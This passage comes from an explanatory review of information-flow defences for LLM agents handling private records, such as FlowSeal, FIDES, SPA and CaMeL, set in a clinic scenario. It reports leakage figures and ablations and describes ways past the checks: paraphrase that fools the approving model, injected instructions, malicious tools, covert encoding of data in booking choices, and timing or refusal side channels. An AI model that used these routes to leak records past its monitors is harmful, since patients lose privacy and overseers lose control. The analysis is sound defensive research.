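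With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, leakage from the shared-work manipulation fell from 52.2% under the strict prompt to 0.5% under FlowSeal. Across all eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences, the earlier, simpler prompt, which leaked far more under the shared-work manipulation. The strict prompt leaked more than FlowSeal and completed fewer harmless tasks.

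The researchers then removed parts of the system and repeated the shared-work test.

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Agent gets no instructions about the checks | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Block everything instead of asking the model | 1.3% | 0% |
| Allow everything instead of asking the model | 24.9% | 79.4% |

In the third row, the labels blocked everything, although none of the tasks needed private information. This over-blocking happened because FlowSeal treats all protected records as if the agent had already read them, every recipient in this test was unknown, and nobody answered requests for consent. All of FlowSeal's usefulness in this test therefore depended on the model that approves releases. Code guarantees that the check happens, but the model decides the result. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record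 can reach an unauthorised recipient unless that model wrongly answers "safe".

Leakage rose from 0.5% to 8.8% without the instructions to the agent, although Shim and colleagues say these instructions aren't critical for security. A likely explanation is that an uninstructed agent attempts more disclosures, and the approving model misses some of them.

The threat model excludes prompt injection. The researchers note that an injected instruction might get information out without triggering the defence, and they leave that problem to better models and separate filters. Even when the interceptor runs, an injected instruction could tell the agent to reword a record, and paraphrase is already the approving model's main weakness. The figures are good evidence that moving the check out of the conversation helps against people who manipulate an agent with plausible requests, but they don't give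 a leakage rate for SPORE or the supplier's email.

In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leakage from 34.7% under PrivacyChecker to zero, but the test counted a leak only when a private fact appeared word for word. When the person whose data it was would have consented if asked, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested, because its agent asked for consent less often. A clinic needs an agent that can release these records as well as complete harmless tasks.

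Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, and they say that the model performs its checks. This seems wrong, since Costa and colleagues use ordinary code to check the labels before each call. FIDES might well have stopped the same manipulations with reader labels enabled, but without a model to give approval, it would probably have blocked many of the harmless tasks too.

### Limiting what each tool may receive

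Gao and colleagues, who developed SPORE, want platforms to classify memories by sensitivity and restrict each tool to the records it needs. They didn't test this defense, but they expect it to block the path their attack used, and argue that injection can't affect it because it works below the level of language.

The proposal in effect treats tools as readers. A weather service would not be on the list of permitted readers for the laboratory result, so the software would refuse to send the result to that service. The limit has to cover everything the agent sends to the tool, not only the memory searches that the tool's replies trigger, because the result may already be in the agent's context, for example if the doctor asked about it five minutes earlier.

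The tools with the strongest claim to sensitive records can also do the most damage with them. In SPORE's main experiment, where all the records were medical, a malicious weather tool with no right to medical data would have received none of them, but a malicious booking tool with that right could still have received them all. In Gao and colleagues' own example of an everyday leak, an agent asked for a medical appointment passes health conditions from memory to a healthcare company.

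The clinic could narrow the booking tool's rights further.

| Limit | What a malicious weather tool can get | What a malicious booking tool can get |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any record | Any record |
| By type of record | No medical records | All medical records |
| By type and current patient | No medical records | This patient's medical records |
| Fixed form, filled in by code | No medical records | This patient's name and preferred time |

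The last row gives the best protection and suits a task as predictable as booking. It is much less suitable for a tool that checks for drug interactions, because that tool needs the whole medication list. Once a company has received a record for a good reason, software at the clinic can't control what happens to it. *Agent libOS* lists this kind of control among the things it doesn't provide.

A fixed form also needs code to fill it in. If a hijacked model chooses among *k* options in each of *n* calls, its choices can carry up to this many bits:

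n × log₂ k

With 16 possible appointment times, each booking can carry 4 bits, so 100 bookings could carry about 50 characters of text. That is slow enough to protect a long medical history from a tool that the clinic rarely uses, but it does little to protect a test result that is either high or normal, because a single booking can carry that one bit.

### Asking the user

When a check blocks something useful, the system can ask the user whether to allow it, but people who see many warnings stop reading them. Costa and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer automatic checks. Tallam and Miller would keep confirmations for riskier actions. They would let the agent read without asking, require a quick confirmation when untrusted data could change the user's own files, and require stronger approval before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders.

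Over-blocking makes this problem worse, because every unnecessary block adds another approval request. If the doctor has to approve each appointment reminder because a laboratory result happens to be in the context, she will soon approve everything. More precise labels would make her approvals more meaningful.

A draft email can conceal a restricted number, so the software should tell the pharmacist which records were used to write it, for example that a message to the sister may draw on the laboratory result. It should also confirm that she has the authority to release that record, because she can approve her own emails but not the disclosure of a result she isn't allowed to see.

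### Refusals, choices and timing

An agent can reveal a record without sending any of it. If the assistant phones the sister only when her brother's potassium is high, she can infer the result from the call. FIDES doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers the direct copying of data but not what an observer can work out from which tools the agent called, or when. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee and rejected it, because an agent that had read a secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders can observe.

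SPA covers choices written into a plan, because a step inherits the label of the condition that leads to it. It would therefore reject the plan to phone the sister, even if the doctor wants the call made. The doctor would have to approve the call as a release of the result.

Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL. If a program contacts an outside server once for each drug on a list, the server's owner can count the drugs. If the program returns an error only when a result is abnormal, the error reveals the result, and a longer delay can also reveal it. They suggest combining repeated calls into one, handling success and failure in the same way, and making sensitive steps always take the same time. The first two are practical for a booking assistant. Constant timing is much harder when a language model's response time varies with the length of its answer.

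The flow check can itself reveal information when it blocks a message. Suppose the assistant normally sends the sister a reminder every Wednesday, but the check blocks it whenever a new laboratory result is in the context. After a few months, she could learn that a missing reminder suggests a new result. The clinic can avoid this by having ordinary scheduling software send the reminders from the appointment record, regardless of what the assistant has read.
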